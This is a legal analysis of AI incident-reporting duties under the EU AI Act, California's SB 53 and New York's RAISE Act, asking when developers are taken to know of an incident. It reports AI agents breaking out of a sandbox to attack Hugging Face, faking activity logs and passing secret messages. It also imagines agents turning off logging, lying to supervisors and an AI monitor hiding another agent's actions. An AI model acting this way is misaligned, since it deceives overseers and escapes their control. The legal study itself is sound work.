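By 5 December 2026, the European Commission's AI Office had not fined any developer over a missing report or announced formal proceedings. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent those requests in late August and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their Article 55 duties.

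In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had filed reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes Virkkunen as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Not knowing could excuse a company or count against it, depending on whether reasonable monitoring would have revealed what the agents were doing.

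Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any case will have to address an exemption that could make fault irrelevant. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its release, although it does apply to testing "in real world conditions". Many of the 2026 break-ins began in internal tests. If the exemption covers them, a developer that stayed silent broke no duty, even if its silence was deliberate. To get around this, Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also fits poorly when an agent was running on a model already on sale.

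Several of the incidents took place before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission might argue that a report still missing on 2 August was a continuing breach, but the developer would probably answer that the fine was retroactive.

### What a data-protection case suggests

No court has yet interpreted the AI Act's rules on fault, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted very similar wording in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The case, *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21), concerned a large German property company that kept tenants' personal data in an archive without an adequate way to check whether it still needed the data or to delete it. Berlin's data-protection authority told the company in 2017 to change the archive, and fined it more than €14 million in 2019.

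A Berlin court ended the case because German law allowed an authority to fine a company only if it could attribute the breach to an identified person in a position of responsibility. On appeal, a higher court asked the Court of Justice whether this requirement was compatible with the GDPR, and whether an authority could fine a company for a breach without any fault.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected both positions. An authority does not have to identify a responsible individual or show that management acted or even knew, but it must establish that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. This bar is fairly low, because a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it realised it was breaking the law.

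The ruling on management should carry over easily to Article 101. In OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, a team saw early signs in May that leaders did not recognise in July. In a case like this, the Commission would not need to prove that an executive understood the signs. It could ask whether the company as a whole handled them carelessly. *Deutsche Wohnen* does not settle whether the team's knowledge also starts the time limit for reporting.

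The Court's test is also relevant to a company whose lawyers wrongly conclude that an event is not reportable. In *Schenker* (2013), a competition case, the Court held that mistaken legal advice did not exempt a company from a fine. A developer might have a stronger defence under Article 55 for now, because the reporting threshold is less settled. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), its draft guidance on Article 73, expressly excludes reports under Article 55. A developer could plausibly argue that a careful company might have read the rule the same way. That argument will weaken as the Commission publishes guidance and decides cases.

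The ruling supports reading Article 99 as allowing fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, although the text does not state that condition. Like Article 99, the GDPR lists the "intentional or negligent character" of a breach among the factors for a fine, and the Court took this as a sign that a fine requires one or the other. EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act six months after the judgment and used almost the same words. If they had wanted authorities to fine companies that were not at fault, they had good reason to say so explicitly.

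There are still good reasons to doubt the inference. The Court relied partly on another GDPR provision, which covers companies that break several rules "intentionally or negligently", and Article 99 has no equivalent. Article 101 does use those words, so a court could conclude that lawmakers chose to require intent or negligence there but not in Article 99. The AI Act also leaves countries more freedom. In *Deutsche Wohnen* the Court stressed that the GDPR itself fixes the substantive conditions for a fine, whereas Article 99 requires each country to set its own rules on penalties.

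The high-risk rules also resemble product-safety law, where the Court has accepted strict liability. In *Reindl* (2014), a case about salmonella in packaged poultry, the Court allowed a country to penalise a food retailer without proof of fault as long as the penalty was proportionate.

The inference is therefore strongest for the breaches that Article 99 lists, where EU law sets the maximum fine and the factors authorities must weigh, and weakest for a missing Article 73 report, whose penalty comes from national law. Until the Court settles the point, a company could be liable without fault for a late report in one EU country but not in another.

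### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is more lenient. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must assess the risks, set up a system for handling safety incidents and submit the results to the science ministry. As enacted, the law does not fine a developer just for failing to submit them. The ministry must first order the company to correct the failure, and a company that disobeys can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A developer that forgot to submit can therefore correct the mistake without being fined, an opportunity that California's legislators removed from SB 53. South Korea's general statute on administrative fines also bars fines for conduct that was neither intentional nor negligent, and it excuses a company that mistakenly believed its conduct was lawful if it had a justifiable reason to believe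 so.

By July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted an incident-reporting mandate for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. China's broader rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, cover network operators in general and group late, omitted, false and concealed reports together. The rules increase the punishment when any of these leads to serious harm, so an operator that overlooked a report can face the same increase as one that hid it.

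## When is a company taken to know about an incident or a test result?

Under most AI laws, a company knows about an incident once someone who works for it has learned the relevant facts. The laws are much less clear about whether that person must also have understood them. The answer can decide whether a company is liable for missing a reporting deadline, because the time limit starts only at its trigger, which is a particular event or state of knowledge.

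Even if a law penalises every late report and accepts no excuses, whether a company was at fault can still matter, depending on when the reporting period starts. If it starts when the incident happens, liability is fully strict, and a company can be late before anyone could have noticed anything. If it starts when a careful company would have noticed the incident, a company that took care is not liable for failing to report an incident it missed. If it starts only when the company recognises the incident, even a company that overlooks one through carelessness never breaks the deadline. Once the period has started, taking care is no defence under any of the three rules, so a company that knows about the incident but emails its report to the wrong address is still late.

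### One incident and three possible starting dates

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent causes an incident that the law requires its developer to report. A log records the incident on day 0, but nobody reads the entry until day 10, when an engineer files it as test noise. On day 50 an outsider alerts the company, which reports the incident on day 52.

| Rule and time limit | Counting from day 0 (log) | Counting from day 10 (engineer) | Counting from day 50 (outsider) |
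|---|---|---|---|
| California: 15 days | 37 days late | 27 days late | On time |
| New York: 72 hours | 49 days late | 39 days late | On time |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days | 47 days late | 37 days late | On time |
| US consumer product rules: up to 15 working days to pass on and investigate, then 24 hours | About 30 days late | About 20 days late | On time |

The last row applies American product-safety rules as if they covered AI models, because those rules give the most detailed account of when a company knows something.

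In New York today, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million whether the company is taken to know on day 0, from the log, or on day 10, from the engineer. A bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. At that rate, the company could owe up to $49 million if it is taken to know on day 0, $39 million if on day 10 and nothing if on day 50.

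### "Discovering" an incident in California

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident," but the Legislature did not define "discovering." The day of the incident is the least likely starting date, because in ordinary English nobody has discovered an event that is recorded only in a log. A California Assembly committee analysis described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, but that was a loose paraphrase.

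The choice between day 10 and day 50 is harder. The company would argue that the engineer discovered only a log entry, and that nobody discovered a critical safety incident until the outsider wrote. The state would answer that the engineer found the event and misjudged it, and that a company should not get 40 extra days because of its own employee's mistake.

Courts have sometimes read "discovery" more broadly than either side would here. In *Merck v. Reynolds* (2010), the US Supreme Court interpreted a time limit for securities lawsuits that started at "discovery" of the facts. It counted facts that a reasonably diligent investor would have found, as well as those the investor actually knew. If a California court followed that approach, and thought a diligent developer would read its logs at once, the 15 days could start on day 0. But a broad reading of the securities time limit keeps old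 claims out of court, whereas SB 53 sets a deadline for reporting. SB 53 also uses "discovers" for a developer that comes across new information after its first report, and there the word plainly means finding out. The better reading starts the 15 days on day 10 if the log entry described the event clearly, and on day 50 if it made sense only with the outsider's evidence.

### "Learning facts" in New York

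New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) leaves less room for that argument. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Somebody has to learn the facts, so an unread log is not enough. If a competent engineer would have recognised an incident in that entry, the report was due on day 13, whatever the engineer privately concluded. Otherwise, the 72 hours start on day 50.

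New York's trigger therefore contains a limited negligence test. It covers a company that reports late because an employee unreasonably misread the evidence, but not one that reports late because nobody checked whether an incident had occurred.

Governor Hochul's memo on signing the original act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only a determination. On its own, that trigger would have let a company postpone its deadline by delaying the determination. The final text has two triggers, determination and reasonable belief, joined by "or". A developer that reached its determination on day 51 might argue that a report on day 52 satisfied one of them, but that reading would make the words about reasonable belief pointless. The state's new AI office, DIGIT, also gives both triggers on its official page,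 according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation. It also recommends recording when staff learned the relevant facts, who assessed them and when the company decided whether to report. Such records would help an honest company prove that the entry looked like noise on day 10, or help the attorney general prove that it did not. The date of an outsider's warning is easier to establish, and in New York members of the public can report a suspected incident directly to the state.

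A proposed federal rule on reporting cyberattacks uses a similar test. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had a "reasonable belief" that it had occurred, according to National Law Review's *Newly Proposed Rule Expanding Cyber Incident Reporting to Affect Financial Services Companies*.

New York kept California's word "discovers" for the separate 24-hour warning about an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If "discovers" means something different from New York's wording for the ordinary report, a company that misreads evidence of such a risk could face a 72-hour deadline for the ordinary report that starts before the 24-hour deadline for the warning.

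### Becoming "aware" in Europe

The EU's general duty to report incidents involving the most capable models has no numbered deadline, so the starting point comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Its deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's "involvement" in the incident, not just of the harm. If a developer read about a hospital's computer failure on Monday but learned only on Friday that its model had caused it, the time would start on Friday. The Code also covers cases in which the company suspects the connection "with reasonable likelihood", so the company doesn't need proof.

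Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report immediately after establishing a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. The outer limit is usually 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the "serious incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* repeats these limits without explaining what awareness requires. Under the guidance, a company that does not yet know whether a disruption of critical infrastructure is irreversible should still send an initial report.

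European guidance on data breaches defines "aware" more clearly. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach after "having become aware" of it. Under the guidance, a company is aware when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly after a first warning before it counts as aware. For instance, if a customer forwards a suspicious email that seems to come from the company, the company becomes aware only when it checks and finds an intruder in its network.

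By that standard, the invented developer was probably not aware on day 10, because its engineer was certain that the entry was noise. But the guidance expects a company to act on an initial alert, and if it does not, and the breach turns out to be real, an authority may treat that as a failure to notify. A regulator could therefore date the failure to a few days after day 10, by which time a short check would have shown whether the entry was noise. The company's best answer would be that the entry was too vague to count as an alert.

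The guidance does not bind anyone who interprets the AI Act, but it covers the same word in another EU reporting duty. It also solves a practical problem that the AI Office will face, which is that companies need time to check a warning and some will use that time to avoid an answer.

### What a careful company would have known

American product-safety law goes further and presumes knowledge that nobody in the company had. The Consumer Product Safety Act penalises those who "knowingly" break its rules, including the duty to report dangerous products. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section defines "knowingly" to cover both actual knowledge and the knowledge that a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have. "Knowingly" normally describes the second-highest level of fault, but here it also covers negligence.

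That definition determines who pays a penalty. The product-safety agency's regulations apply the same idea to when the time to report begins. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Imputed knowledge* (2013), the agency treats a firm as having information once it reaches an official or employee who could reasonably be expected to appreciate its significance. The agency also presumes that the firm knows what a reasonable person in its position would know. This presumption was still in the Code in February 2026.

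The Code of Federal Regulations' *Time computations* (2005) sets out how long each step should take:

- Information should normally reach the person responsible for reporting within 5 working days.
- If it is not clearly reportable, the firm may investigate for up to 10 working days, or longer if it can show that this is reasonable.
- The firm should report within 24 hours of having information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a report is due.

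After the 10 days, the agency presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. The engineer's judgment that the entry was "noise" would not protect the company, because the rule depends on whether someone in that job could be expected to see the entry's significance, and a test engineer probably could. If each step took the full time allowed, the report would be due around day 32, so the company would be about 20 days late.

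Starting from day 0 is harder to justify even here. The regulation explains the presumption mainly through a firm's duty to check "complaints or other representations". That duty fits a toymaker that receives complaints from parents better than an AI developer with millions of unread log entries. The agency could still argue that a reasonable developer reads certain logs every day, but it would have to show which logs.

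These rules give a company more time to report than New York does, but fewer grounds for arguing that the reporting period never began. They also make it easier to report in doubtful cases, because a company can file a report while denying that its product is dangerous. None of the AI laws compared here expressly presumes knowledge in this way. California and New York come close indirectly, by requiring large developers to follow their own published procedures for identifying incidents.

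### Adding up what employees know

In a large company, the relevant facts may be spread across several people, none of whom knows enough to be worried. Some American courts then apply the collective knowledge doctrine, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees have learned in their work. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1987.

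Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. His bank filed no reports, and a jury convicted it of 31 felonies. The crime required wilfulness, so prosecutors had to prove that the bank knew it had to report the withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, the bank knew all of it.

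The bank objected that the instruction allowed a jury to convict it for negligently maintaining a poor communications network. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among employees as they divide work, and cannot plead innocence on the ground that no single employee connected the facts.

One engineer at an AI developer might notice a gap in a log, another might see that an agent ran a command that turns logging off, and a third might have a message in which the agent assured its supervisor that the log was complete. Each observation is only slightly odd by itself, but together they are evidence that the agent deceived its developer to avoid monitoring, which can be a critical safety incident. If the doctrine applied, the company would have learned of the deception once all three engineers had seen their part of the evidence.

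*Bank of New England* gives only limited support for that result. The jury heard that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer", so the conviction may not have needed the doctrine. The judge's example was also about combining employees' knowledge of a legal rule, not their knowledge of events, although the appeals court's reasoning covers both. And combined knowledge was not enough for a conviction, because prosecutors also had to show that an employee had wilfully failed to file or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

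Another federal appeals court was more sceptical in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a civil case about false claims for government money. It threw out a verdict because the jury could have found that the company acted knowingly by combining pieces of information that different employees held innocently. The court thought the statute required a more culpable state of mind.

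This criticism is strongest when the government accuses a company of lying or of wilfully breaking the law. It is weaker when a court is only deciding when a deadline started. But under SB 53, a company can be penalised for missing the deadline even if it didn't do so wilfully. If a court combined employees' knowledge to start the 15 days, a company could be liable because of poor internal communication, which was the bank's complaint.

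New York's wording fits the doctrine better than California's. Several facts can be "sufficient" together even if none is sufficient alone, but it is a stretch to say that anyone has discovered an incident when the only signs of it are three oddities that no one has connected. The same issue could arise with the signs of trouble that an OpenAI team saw in late May, if those events were reportable under a law that applied at the time.

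### Choosing not to know

Courts can also treat a company as knowing something it deliberately avoided finding out. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court held that this was wilful blindness and treated the manufacturer as if it had known of the patent. A company is wilfully blind if it believes that a fact very probably exists and deliberately acts to avoid learning of it. The Court considered this a stricter standard than recklessness or negligence.

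A manager who hears that an agent has probably escaped and orders staff to delete the logs unread would be wilfully blind. The engineer who filed the log entry as noise was not, because the engineer looked at the entry and misjudged it. A manager who cancels log reviews to save money, knowing that staff might miss an incident, is reckless but probably not wilfully blind.

The doctrine therefore covers only the most blatant cases. If only actual knowledge triggers the duty to report, a company that reads its logs and misjudges them can still be worse off than one that never reads them, which gives developers a reason not to look. The EU Code partly counters this by requiring signatories to look for incidents and to tell users and other outsiders about any direct channels for reporting them. A signatory that had such a channel but never told anyone about it could not easily blame the outsider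 for writing only on day 50.

### Test results

American deadlines for disclosing test results mostly depend on dates rather than on what the company knows, so a company cannot defend an incomplete system card by showing that its writers did not know about the second biology test. The same is true of the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. New York's regulator currently wants these within 30 days of the quarter's end, according to the National Law Review.

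Knowledge matters more when an outside firm runs the tests. SB 53 requires a developer to summarize the assessments conducted under its framework and does not limit the summary to tests run by the developer's own staff. The developer could therefore have to include a contractor's result even if the contractor forgot to send it. The developer's deadline for reporting an incident might also start when the contractor learns of it. American courts usually treat a company as knowing what its agents learn in their work for it, but an independent testing firm is not always legally an agent. Under European data-breach guidance, by contrast, a company generally becomes aware of a breach only when its contractor informs it.

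Under the EU Code, a signatory must update its report to the AI Office within a reasonable time of becoming aware that its case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. A much higher biology score found a week after release could undermine that case. If nobody noticed the score, this duty would not apply. But signatories must also normally update the reports on their most capable models every six months, which could bring a forgotten result to light.

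### When only an AI has noticed

Suppose that in the earlier example an AI monitor, a model that reviews the work of other agents, reads the log on day 0 and flags the entry as a probable break-in at another company. The monitor then closes its own alert as a duplicate, and no person sees the alert until day 50.

None of the four triggers mentions software. The product-safety regulations refer to an "official or employee", and the collective knowledge doctrine combines what employees know. American agency law has traditionally treated a computer program as a tool of the person using it. On that view, the alert is just another record, so the time to report in California and New York would start on day 50. A rule of presumed knowledge could start it earlier, since a reasonable company would read serious alerts from a monitor it had installed to find incidents.

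The traditional view fits poorly when the monitor does an employee's job and produces alerts in plain English. If a human reviewer had written the same alert on day 0, New York's 72-hour period would probably have started that day. A developer could therefore postpone its deadlines by replacing reviewers with software, even if the software were better at spotting incidents.

If every alert counted as the company's knowledge, staff would have 72 hours to find any real incident among the false alarms. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,000 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed would produce about 1,400 of them. The data-breach guidance takes a more workable approach, giving the company a short time to check an alert but requiring it to start promptly and have someone responsible for the check. New York's AI office, which can make rules implementing the RAISE Act, could set a fixed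 period for a person to review a serious alert.

In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew. On that approach, a company would not know about a monitor's alert until a person saw it. But the programs in that case followed fixed rules, so the reasoning does not easily apply to a monitor whose outputs its makers cannot predict.

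A monitor might also close an alert to hide what another agent had done. When an employee acting against the company's interests conceals something, courts often don't treat the company as knowing it. A developer could ask for the same exception for its software. The concealment might then be a second critical safety incident, if the monitor is a frontier model and its deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. In California, the developer would have to report the deception within 15 days of discovering it.

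## What happened when AI disclosure duties were first tested in 2026?

The first tests had produced no penalty by early December 2026, and they did not settle how the law treats an unintentional failure to disclose. A California official told legislators that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face was not serious enough to require a report. A watchdog's claim that OpenAI left out risk ratings it was required to publish remains an allegation. California sued OpenAI in November, but it relied on older laws and accused the company of knowing misconduct.

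### When Hugging Face and OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it. On 16 July, the company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found a break-in earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish.

According to the dates in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach the same day, apparently unaware of its own part in it. On 19 July OpenAI found an attack on its own internal systems and began to cancel the affected credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials too, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models, including one it had not yet released, were responsible.

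OpenAI went public in a blog post about a day after it recognised its role. If SB 53 had required a report, the company would have had 15 days from 20 July, until 4 August, to file it. The post was not a report to the state, but a spokesperson said OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

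The weeks before the attack are much less clear. An OpenAI team saw early signs of trouble in late May, but no outsider has established who should have understood them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, investigated with OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had investigated. Their findings therefore can't show whether OpenAI missed the signs through negligence or saw the risk and carried on.

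### Why California did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack caused none of these. That leaves deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, checked the attack against each condition in that category:

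- **The model deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring.** They thought this possible but unproven in July. The evidence is stronger now, because METR later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.
- **It did so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.** They considered this arguably met. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had not designed the test to produce an attack on a real company. Some press accounts describe SB 53 as excluding safety evaluations altogether, but the exclusion is narrower than that.
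- **The deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.** They thought this the hardest to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

The official view can be disputed even on the last condition. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A company that describes an event that way would struggle to argue that the event showed no increase in risk, though it could still deny that the increase was material or that the risk was catastrophic. Snow's conclusion was reasonable, but a court could reach another. SB 53 does not make the emergency office's opinion binding on the attorney general, who decides whether to sue. A developer that stayed silent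 about a similar event could at least cite the opinion when asking for leniency.

If the official view is right, OpenAI's motives made no difference to its reporting duty. It would have owed no report whether it had knowingly hidden the attack from the first day or never noticed it. Whether a company's failure to report was innocent matters only if the law required a report.

A threshold tied to deaths and catastrophes also produces little new information because, as Arnold and Llerena argue, the government will usually hear about mass casualties without a company's help. The deception category could reveal more, but developers must often decide whether it applies before they have investigated, even though reporting is partly meant to gather the facts needed for that decision. Officials will also have trouble spotting honest mistakes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy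 and consumer protection committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If a company sends no reports, the state can't tell whether the company had nothing to report, missed something or hid it.

### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's allegation concerns test results. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for every danger except manipulation.

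According to Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, the Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times. OpenAI gave no tiers when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and instead rated these models under its older Preparedness Framework. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below "High" for AI self-improvement. The Midas Project says that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

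OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied. It says that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. No court has ruled on the allegation.

Both sides can cite the wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI says the document is its framework for the purposes of California law, so SB 53 obliges the company to follow it. OpenAI also says that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a model's remaining risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports at launch. But it says that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and that its loss-of-control tiers, apart from self-improvement, are still exploratory. It never expressly promises to publish each model's tier.

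The missing tiers don't show whether OpenAI assigned them internally. If OpenAI assigned GPT-5.6 a loss-of-control tier but left it out of the system card, it followed its framework on that point but may have breached the separate duty to summarise its results. If it never assigned a tier, it may have breached the framework, unless it can show that a tier was not appropriate or practicable. OpenAI could also argue that the self-improvement rating in the card counts as a loss-of-control result, since its framework treats self-improvement as one source of that risk. But that rating would cover only part of the category, which also includes a model's ability to deceive and to act without permission.

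### If OpenAI honestly read its framework differently

A court would have to decide what the framework means, regardless of what OpenAI sincerely believed. If the court accepted OpenAI's reading, there would be no violation. If it accepted the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI would be liable even if it had acted honestly, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow a framework or publish a result. The maximum penalty would be $3 million if the court counted each of the three releases as one violation. Honesty could reduce the penalty only if the "severity" of a violation includes fault. OpenAI could rely on the good-faith exception if the attorney general instead challenged its public claim to have complied.

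Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but they also hesitate to penalise anyone under a rule whose meaning was unclear. That reluctance normally protects a company from a legislature's poor drafting. OpenAI wrote this rule itself, so it has a weaker claim that the unclear wording misled it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project similarly argues that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 and only have to follow them. This argument is persuasive where a company has made a firm promise, but less so where it wrote "where appropriate and practicable", because any reader can see from those words that the company kept some discretion.

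The omission also matters more for some dangers than for others. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, which describes much the same ability as the top cyber tier, so readers lost little by not seeing the tier. If the Midas Project is right that no published rating covered loss of control, the public had no similar substitute for that missing tier. A court that measured severity by lost information should treat the loss-of-control omission as more serious, even if both omissions had the same innocent cause.

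OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in February over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It had published this interpretation in the safety report released with the model, which is some evidence of good faith, since a company hiding a breach would be unlikely to publish its reasoning. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and saw no ambiguity. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it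 was investigating.

After February, OpenAI knew that outsiders would hold it to its exact words, so a court that found the May framework ambiguous as well could reasonably be less forgiving.

Other developers have had similar disputes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's own case, includes an example from Google. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February it updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said that its existing evaluations applied, and later that it had run additional ones. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such questions before a model goes on sale.

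Penalising honest misreadings could also lead companies to promise less, because a developer with a vague framework has fewer promises to break by accident. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's voluntary safety policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic may have had other reasons for writing it that way.

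### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. It alleges that the company "knowingly" developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also says in its complaint that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported cases are not confirmed cyberattacks.

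OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, the Associated Press reports. No court has ruled on the allegations. Lecher reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the company has failed to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents. However, that complaint concerns answers to an investigator, not a duty to volunteer information.

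The Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To show that a practice is fraudulent, the state has to prove only that it was likely to mislead the public, not that the company intended to deceive. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state says OpenAI assured people that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight. If that assurance was untrue and likely to mislead, OpenAI could be liable even if the people who wrote it believed it.

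The state would have a weaker case over what OpenAI left out than over what it said. California courts generally treat an omission as fraudulent only if it contradicts something the company said or if the company had a duty to disclose the missing fact, and the emergency office has said that SB 53 did not require a report of the attack. A claim that a practice was "unlawful" depends on a violation of another law, so the state would have to prove fault if that law requires it.

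This part of the case could undercut SB 53's protection for honest and reasonable statements, because the older law has no such exception. OpenAI might argue that legislators meant the exception to apply everywhere. But in *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court ruled that a law blocks an unfair-competition claim only if it permits the conduct, not if it merely fails to forbid it. SB 53 exempts honest, reasonable statements from its own ban without going as far as permitting misleading ones, and it preserves remedies under other laws.

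Public nuisance requires more fault. It means an unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as public safety. The state must normally show that the defendant caused it intentionally, negligently or through an unusually dangerous activity. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), California won a nuisance case against paint makers after proving that they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was hazardous. This helps explain why Bonta alleges knowledge as well as foreseeability. Proof that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack would support negligence, but the case would be more like *ConAgra* if the state proved that OpenAI knew. A nuisance claim usually leads to an order to stop or repair the harm, so any civil penalty would come from the unfair-competition claim.

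### How a judge would set the penalty

California wants each defendant to pay the Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The judge must consider the seriousness, persistence and duration of the misconduct, the number of violations, whether the defendant acted wilfully, and its assets and liabilities. The judge must therefore take fault into account, which SB 53 does not clearly require because it leaves "severity" undefined.

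The number of violations can affect the penalty far more than fault does. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the two companies would owe at most $400,000 between them, less than SB 53's maximum for a single missing report. If it counted each Californian who read a misleading safety statement, a million readers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion per company. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over marketing that misstated or left out the risks of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the trial judge had counted individual marketing communications as violations, for a total of more than 240,000.

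Even if the state proved that OpenAI acted knowingly, the case would offer little guidance on developers that fail to report by accident. The state mainly accuses the company of knowing its tests were dangerous, but a company can knowingly run a dangerous test and then forget to report what happened. The state could also win the unfair-competition claim without proving knowledge, and a settlement might leave that question undecided. The most useful outcome for honest failures would be a ruling that OpenAI sincerely made a misleading statement, followed by a decision on how much its sincerity reduced the penalty.

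### The Tumbler Ridge claims

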